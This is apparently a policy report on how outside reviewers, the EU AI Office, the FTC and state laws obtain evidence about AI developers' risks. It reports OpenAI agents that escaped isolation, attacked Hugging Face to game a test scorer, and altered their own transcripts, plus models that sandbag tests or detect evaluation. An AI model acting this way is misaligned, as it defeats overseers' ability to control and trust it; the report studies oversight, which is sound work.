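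White-box tools improved the investigator's results on some models and worsened them on others. Averaged over five such tools, the investigator's success rate rose from 40 to 47 percent on the easiest group of models but fell by almost 4 percentage points on the hardest. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to confess to faults they didn't have, so the investigator wasted time on false leads.

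These results count against the idea that seeing inside a model always helps. But the best black-box tools needed more than an ordinary chat window. They let the investigator write the beginning of the model's reply or have the model continue raw text, and a developer can block both. In some outside reviews, such as the Hugging Face investigation, the reviewers couldn't even query the main model involved. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

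The investigator often made poor use of its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did. In other runs, a tool pointed to the hidden behavior and the investigator misread the clue. Human experts may do better, but they too need practice with unfamiliar tools. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 models whose hidden behaviors they already knew. An outside reviewer would need similar practice models, and the developer is in the best position to build realistic ones from its own system.

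## Outside reviewers who work on terms agreed with the developer

A reviewer without a court order needs the developer's agreement to get models, logs and other material. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time. They add that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so the developer and the reviewer have to settle its meaning for each review.

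The reviewer and the developer first agree on the scope, meaning the questions the reviewer may try to answer. The developer has more power here because it can decline. A respected reviewer can also refuse, which hurts the developer if it wants the public to believe its claims. The developer then decides which models, records and staff the reviewer sees, and the reviewer often can't tell what is missing. The reviewer has the most freedom during the analysis, but may depend on the developer's computers or computing credits.

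The developer then comments on a draft. The reviewer can reject the comments, but they come from people who know the system better and whose company will decide whether to grant access again. The contract usually also lets the developer redact information from the report before others may read it.

Publication terms differ widely. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. METR had more freedom when it assessed four companies earlier that year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

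Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, accepted tighter terms when they tested OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had done so. Without that disclosure, readers can't tell whether anything was redacted.

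### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July 2026, just over two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation's terms and findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist.

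The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behavior?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The others resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, but the agreement left out three of METR's topics: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the intrusion, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI had been careless would need answers on most of these topics.

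OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit but invited the reviewers back twice, for a total of six days. At first they had about 285 transcripts, the records of what each agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI had assembled these by searching for signs of intrusion, which would tend to pick out the agents most involved in the attack. For the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. The reviewers traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. They revised their report substantially after each return visit, which they couldn't have done if OpenAI had held them to two days.

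The reviewers examined about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They worked unpaid, with $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or query the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said the model was unavailable to its own researchers too.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a security test in which many tasks were impossible, and they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Their written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. Hugging Face could have detected an intrusion from its own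 logs, but it couldn't have learned the agents' motives from them.

The agents had altered some of the records. The reviewers found only small, obvious changes, in about 7 percent of transcripts, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

Nobody could have read all the evidence in six days. If each transcript were a million words long, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 40 working years to read them all. The reviewers therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent or so of the agents involved. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the reviewers didn't catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were investigating, and the reviewers couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had lied. Using another company's model would have avoided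 this conflict of interest, but OpenAI might have been unwilling to share its raw transcripts with a competitor.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms of the review. The reviewers reported only one important redaction marked in the text, which concerned how OpenAI trained and used the unreleased model. In response to OpenAI's comments on the draft, the reviewers made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. Readers can't tell whether those edits made the report clearer or milder.

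Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticized the short visits and the reliance on AI analysis, and concluded that this was "not exactly a complete study". The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the reviewers had listed the same limitations themselves. They still thought the exercise set an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI's staff as forthcoming. They had enough evidence to give useful answers to most of the seven questions. Their report can't settle whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack, because OpenAI never agreed to let them investigate that.

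### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its evidence

The reviewers in the Hugging Face case gathered facts about one incident, whereas METR judges the arguments Anthropic makes in its risk reports. The first of these reviews was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts and further evidence in writing and in conversation, and both organizations revised their documents several times. METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance.

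In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews of the same report, one of the version it first received and one of Anthropic's revised version. It advises readers to use the first review. Publishing both creates a record of what Anthropic originally considered adequate evidence.

In March, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was over how well Anthropic's tests could detect such behavior, because the model might have recognized that it was being tested. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that the tests had missed. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

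The May review concerned the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic rated this risk very low. METR agreed, but added that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Part of that evidence was a survey about how the model was used inside the company. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Its earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters more in a small survey and would be hard for a reader to detect from a summary. It thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

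METR agreed with the rating because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields.

Anthropic then planned changes to the public report, and METR updated its review to cover them. The main finding of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was still that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

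Anthropic's next report, published in August, was 186 pages long. It raised the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed that section in October and agreed with the rating as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as intended. METR called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

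METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR agreed with Anthropic in all three of these 2026 reviews, but for different reasons. It relied on an uneventful public release in March, on its own tests and the lack of contrary reports in May, and on the models' limited abilities in October. These reasons will become weaker as models improve, and a developer will then need the stronger evidence that METR found missing.

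### A study without its best evidence

METR returned to the question of faster AI research in a much deeper study, working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

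METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this figure is very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

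Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. thezvi observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. Even well-informed people had underestimated the change. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

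METR also criticized Anthropic, which had given it access. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. This criticism is better evidence of METR's independence than the headline finding, because a company preparing to sell shares may not mind hearing that its products are improving quickly.

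METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In its redaction statement, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

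Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

That is a serious reason, but it applies to almost any strong evidence about what speeds up AI research, so the more convincing the evidence is, the more likely a developer is to withhold it. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Another expert might reach a different conclusion from the same material, so trusting METR's honesty isn't enough to settle the question.

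### Reviewers inside the company

Both developers have since agreed to host reviewers for longer. The negotiations were difficult, partly because the information a company most wants to protect may be what a reviewer needs to assess a risk. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open.

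On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying the inner workings of its models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the program also supported its commitments under a White House accord on independent assessments.

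The table compares the main terms, using CNA's report, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and the announcements thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate topic for each assessor; METR starts with one large training run |
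| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and documents |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Apollo speaks mainly with employees OpenAI has approved |
| Control over publication | No veto, but narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
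| Disclosing redactions | METR can publicly challenge them | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Accounts of Anthropic's terms differ on one point. CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR, while UA.News says Anthropic can remove them from a report. The difference matters because a reviewer who has seen a document can take it into account even if the report leaves it out.

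METR's terms are also the best that Anthropic offers. The company is creating three tiers of access, and reviewers in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier.

OpenAI's terms disappointed many safety researchers because Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

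Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule keeps rumors out of a report, but together with the approved list, it gives worried employees good reason to stay silent.

Recent dismissals may add to that reluctance. According to thezvi, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He said OpenAI was quietly walking back Altman's promise.

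OpenAI replied that embedded reviews have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the list. It also acknowledged that METR's initial scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's work is closer to ordinary contracting, since its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

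### What a small team can check

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that reviewers with employee-level access would also get an employee's volume of documents and spend most of their time keeping up. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and procedures that have been examined for decades. Developers also choose their own reviewers, which banks can't do.

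Krell is right that six people can't cover everything. Suppose they can read 2 percent of a developer's internal records, chosen at random. If evidence of a problem appears in 50 records, they have a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one. If it appears in only one, the chance is 2 percent, and doubling the team would raise it to 4 percent.

An employee who tells the review team where to look can help far more than six extra readers. Restricting conversations with staff may therefore harm a review more than having a small team does, and Anthropic's terms are much better than OpenAI's on this point.

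A small team can also prove that a weakness exists without reviewing the whole company. METR says one of its employees spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Two people did the same at OpenAI in another three weeks.

Deep access matters most when the evidence never leaves the company. Nobody outside could have read the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face attack or seen how much faster Anthropic's unreleased models were improving. Early access also helps because a reviewer who arrives after a release or a lawsuit may find that logs have disappeared and staff have left. Six people inside a company can therefore discover things that are hidden from a much larger group outside, though Krell's objection is still a good reason not to treat their silence as approval.

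### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the developer. At the second level, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the developer's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. The highest level is continuous verification that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point for developers of advanced models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The upper levels require methods that researchers still have to develop.

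By this standard, the Hugging Face investigation was at or near the lowest level. It lasted six days and covered one incident, and the reviewers had to accept OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. OpenAI's new agreements allow more time but still split the review of the company into narrow topics. METR's arrangement at Anthropic appears closest to the second level because it covers incidents and safety practices as well as models. Whether it reaches that level will depend on what METR sees in practice and how much of it Anthropic lets METR publish.

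None of these arrangements comes close to the highest level, because the developer can still choose what to show and can decline to renew the agreement. After METR published its study of Anthropic, thezvi endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, and urged lawmakers to obtain the unredacted report.

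## What regulators and legislators can compel

METR could publish only what Anthropic approved. A regulator or legislature can demand documents and punish a refusal, but it has to know which documents to ask for and needs people who can evaluate them.

### A case under the EU AI Act

The European Commission both investigates and decides cases against providers of general-purpose models, and its AI Office does most of the work. The AI Act and the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set the procedure. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

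The office usually starts with a voluntary discussion of the provider's safety practices, which the European Commission calls a "first tool of choice". If that isn't enough, Article 91 of the Act allows a formal request for information. The request can cover the documents that providers must keep and anything else needed to assess compliance. A provider risks a fine if it doesn't answer or if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, even if its lawyers wrote the answer.

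In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to 24 August, five days earlier than Mondaq does, and notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Answering a simple request is optional for some AI systems, as Mondaq explains, but mandatory for providers of general-purpose models.

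If the answers are insufficient, the office can test the model itself under Article 92. It can also test the model without requesting information first if it suspects a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. In both cases, it must first consult a board of member-state representatives.

The Commission can demand much better access than outside reviewers have been able to negotiate. It can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it and anything else the provider's own employees can use. The provider may not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, which addresses the worry that a provider that sees the tests will adjust the model's answers to them.

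The European Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests on its behalf. Before it appoints an expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert had with this or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the best-qualified people work for organizations with such agreements. The Commission's list of scientific panel members, whom it can appoint directly, includes Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who investigated the Hugging Face attack under terms agreed with OpenAI. The rule doesn't automatically exclude anyone, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence it is willing to give up to get experienced experts.

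The Commission opens formal proceedings if it is considering a fine. Before then, it can request information and test a model. In an urgent case, it can also keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act.

Next, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, and the Commission can ignore anything that arrives late. It can extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons.

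The provider can see the evidence against it only at this stage. It receives every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential information redacted. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file, which is unredacted, and they may not show it to their client. They have a week to ask for a version that the provider may read. Neither the provider nor these advisers can see the internal documents of the Commission or its expert panel.

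These restrictions protect other companies that supplied evidence, but they also mean the engineers who know the model best can't check all of it. OpenAI can easily hire outside experts, but a small European provider might struggle to find and brief them within 21 days. The Commission would then have the advantage in technical evidence as well as legal power.

The Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a provider with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum is more than its entire turnover, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

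Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

A provider may also offer to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Such a case could end like a settled lawsuit, without a public finding about what went wrong.

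The provider can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The court can also review every other decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each formal step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. By then the developer will probably have retired the model, so the Commission needs to secure its evidence early.

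### The first likely cases

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against any model provider. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open cases against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

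Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments.

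The developers' best defense may be that the Act doesn't cover what happened. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies for this reason. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

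*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) supports a fairly broad reading of the Act. A company that connects a model to tools and uses the resulting system internally may have "put it into service", in which case the Act treats the model as if it were on the market. The exemption for scientific research covers only systems built solely for that purpose. But this argument is stronger for a model that already writes a company's code than for one still being tested. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model, so the Commission could lose on this point even with all the evidence it needs.

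People outside the Commission have unequal chances of starting a case. According to Help Net Security, the public complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel for those complaints, and the Commission must hear such a company before closing a case the company started. Insiders can report anonymously. A person injured by a chatbot can write to the AI Office but has no comparable right to be heard.

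The Commission also faces political pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, as Soares reports. Researchers and civil society groups still urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizers, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

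A regulator with the power to compel evidence may also lack the staff to use that power often. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied how nine other industries arrange audits and estimated that the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, several times the number who now work on safety at the EU's AI Office. They call this a first approximation. They did not measure how well the audits in those industries work, so hundreds may be too many or too few.

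### The FTC's demands

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, instead uses its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It can issue civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas, for documents, written information and testimony. A 10-year FTC resolution has made these demands easier for staff to use in AI investigations.

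PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports that the FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered the incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems, as well as privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC also plans to subpoena other organizations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

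The FTC can win a case without proving that a model is dangerous in general. It could show that a company misled customers about its safeguards by comparing the company's advertising with its internal test results. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the agency has also acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect customers' data. This law fits less well when the dangers are in a model that the company has never advertised and nobody outside it can use.

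If a company refuses to comply with an FTC demand, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce it. The FTC's investigations are not public, so an injured user's lawyers can't count on seeing what the agency finds and may have to fight for the same documents themselves.

### What California and New York require

Two state laws require large developers of advanced models to report without being asked. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The table draws on Kwon and Casper's comparison.

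| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Report on risks from internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, with a yearly review | Yes, with a yearly review |
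| Register with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who handle these risks | No equivalent |

Neither law gives officials a way to check whether the quarterly summaries are accurate. Developers send their conclusions about risk but keep the underlying test data and logs. An official who saw only a summary would probably have missed the weaknesses that METR found in Anthropic's evidence.

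Developers also have some control over when they must report. Their frameworks have to cover decisions to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A developer sets its own criteria for when a changed model needs new disclosures. If it retrains a model a little every day, it could treat each change as too small to report, even if the model is much more capable by the end of the quarter.

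### A complaint from public documents

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, so outsiders can check the developer's conduct against it. In February 2026, The Midas Project, the small watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group didn't need access to the model because it could compare two documents that OpenAI had published.

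In its safety report, OpenAI treated the model as having high cybersecurity capability. For models at that level, its framework called for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It read its framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity capability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods, and it didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it.

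The Midas Project made a serious argument that took few resources to put together. But the group couldn't test OpenAI's judgment about autonomy without access to the model or the internal results. It couldn't sue either, because only California's attorney general can enforce this part of SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The dispute also shows a weakness in letting developers write the rules they must follow. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the law may reward companies for promising less.

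### Models that regulators don't know about

User complaints, researchers' tests and news coverage all show that a public model exists, but a model used only inside a company may leave no evidence of its existence. Kwon and Casper argue that this creates a circular problem. To establish that a law covers a model, a regulator may need to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do and how the company uses it, but may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

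The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, Kwon and Casper's clearest example, would let the US Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers. But officials would first have to know which companies to ask, and a company could run a powerful model internally for years without drawing their attention. New York's register would solve part of the problem by identifying the developers, but it wouldn't list the models each of them runs.

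If a regulator already knows the developer, a good first request would be a list of all its models above a certain size. Article 91 seems broad enough to allow this if the list is necessary to assess compliance. The developer could object that the Act doesn't cover a model that never leaves its research department, which would reopen the dispute over the research exemption. It could also leave a model off the list and risk a fine only if someone discovered the omission.

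The EU requires providers to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But Kwon and Casper point out that the EU's code of practice requires a detailed report on a model only when it goes on the market. For an internal model, the Commission mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety process and reports of serious incidents. It might therefore learn that a model exists, and later that something has gone wrong, but little about the months in between. Employees who report concerns can fill some of that gap, if they recognize the problem and are willing to risk their careers.

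### Questions under oath in New York

Legislators can question companies in public. The New York City Council did so at a hearing on AI safety on 5 October 2026, while considering 10 bills to regulate AI in the city. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to take part after Council Speaker Julie Menin's office warned that they could be subpoenaed, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Meta also sent a representative.

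SpaceXAI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's SpaceX, did not attend the council hearing despite a subpoena, so only the companies that did attend faced questions. Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. A company with good lawyers can therefore avoid being questioned on camera and dispute the council's powers later.

Menin asked the four representatives under oath to promise not to release a model that had failed an internal test or an evaluation by a third party the company hadn't chosen. ABC Color reports that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answered that the company wouldn't release models it didn't consider safe. This promise is much weaker because OpenAI would still decide what counts as safe. Dwyer also acknowledged that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were not enough.

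*‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that none of the four would give a probability for the worst case. Meta's Shane Cahill said he didn't want to be imprecise. Google's Alice Friend said science offered no rigorous basis for assigning precise probabilities to certain catastrophic risks. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company had worked on measuring risk for four years and published its views on how likely certain threats were.

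These answers may reveal little. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe, so Friend's answer may have been correct. A refusal to say how many times the company's agents had left their test environments that year would have been far more revealing, because a developer can count such incidents.

Three former employees of AI developers were more willing to give estimates. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September and testified voluntarily, thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path. A former Google DeepMind researcher put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. These personal judgments come from people who no longer have access to the companies' evidence. They show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not which estimate is right.

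Former employees are more useful as witnesses to what they saw at work. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at the companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. A regulator could test this by asking for code review records. Daniel Kokotajlo said OpenAI took days to discover the Hugging Face attack, but he had left the company long before the attack happened, so the council would need OpenAI's records to confirm the delay.

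Oral questioning works best when it commits a company to a specific statement. If a witness says under oath that every agent's activity is monitored and a later subpoena produces records of unmonitored runs, the contradiction is valuable evidence. Questioning can also expose what a company refuses to promise. But it is a poor way to find out whether a model is safe, because a council member can't rerun a test during a hearing, and a company's policy director can truthfully say she doesn't know the technical details.

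### Too much information

A regulator can also receive more information than it can use. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), by the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, describes this problem in US agency rulemaking. An agency has to consider every significant comment on a proposed rule, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency overlooks one. But a company can submit as much as it likes. It can easily raise hundreds of technical points, any of which might support a later lawsuit.

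When a company submits a large volume of material to an agency, officials spend their time answering it. Public interest groups don't have the resources to read everything, let alone respond, so many drop out and the agency hears mostly from the industry it regulates. Wagner called this "information capture". The company doesn't have to hide anything or lie, and it may not even intend to overwhelm the agency, since lawyers have good reason to put every possible objection on record.

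In a later study of 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) found that industry submitted about 81 percent of the public comments, while public interest groups submitted about 4 percent. A large number of comments doesn't prove that anyone meant to flood the agency.

Evidence of the same problem in AI regulation is mostly indirect so far. No regulator has publicly shown that a developer overwhelmed it with documents. The Commission seems to have anticipated the risk, because it requires replies to be clearly structured and limits them to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or roughly 40,000 words in total. But annexes don't count toward the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length, so a developer can still send a great deal of material.

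Some of the rules may encourage excessive disclosure, because a provider that risks a fine for an incomplete answer has a reason to include anything that might be relevant. The FTC's 50-page demands will probably also produce huge numbers of documents. AI makes it easy to generate more, as METR and Redwood Research found when their analysis agents wrote over a thousand pages about a single incident.

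Regulators may still be able to read ordinary documents themselves. If 30 providers each sent the AI Office 1,000 pages, its 34 regulation and compliance staff could divide the pages and read them in about 30 hours each, at two minutes a page. But a regulator would probably need AI models to read raw logs as long as those from the Hugging Face attack, and the best models may come from the company under investigation.

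California's and New York's quarterly summaries don't overwhelm officials with records, but they contain too little to check. A regulator could learn more in the same reading time by asking for a summary and an index of the underlying records, then choosing a random sample herself. If the sample contradicts the summary, she has a specific reason to demand the rest.

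## Urgent government orders against a model and their review in court

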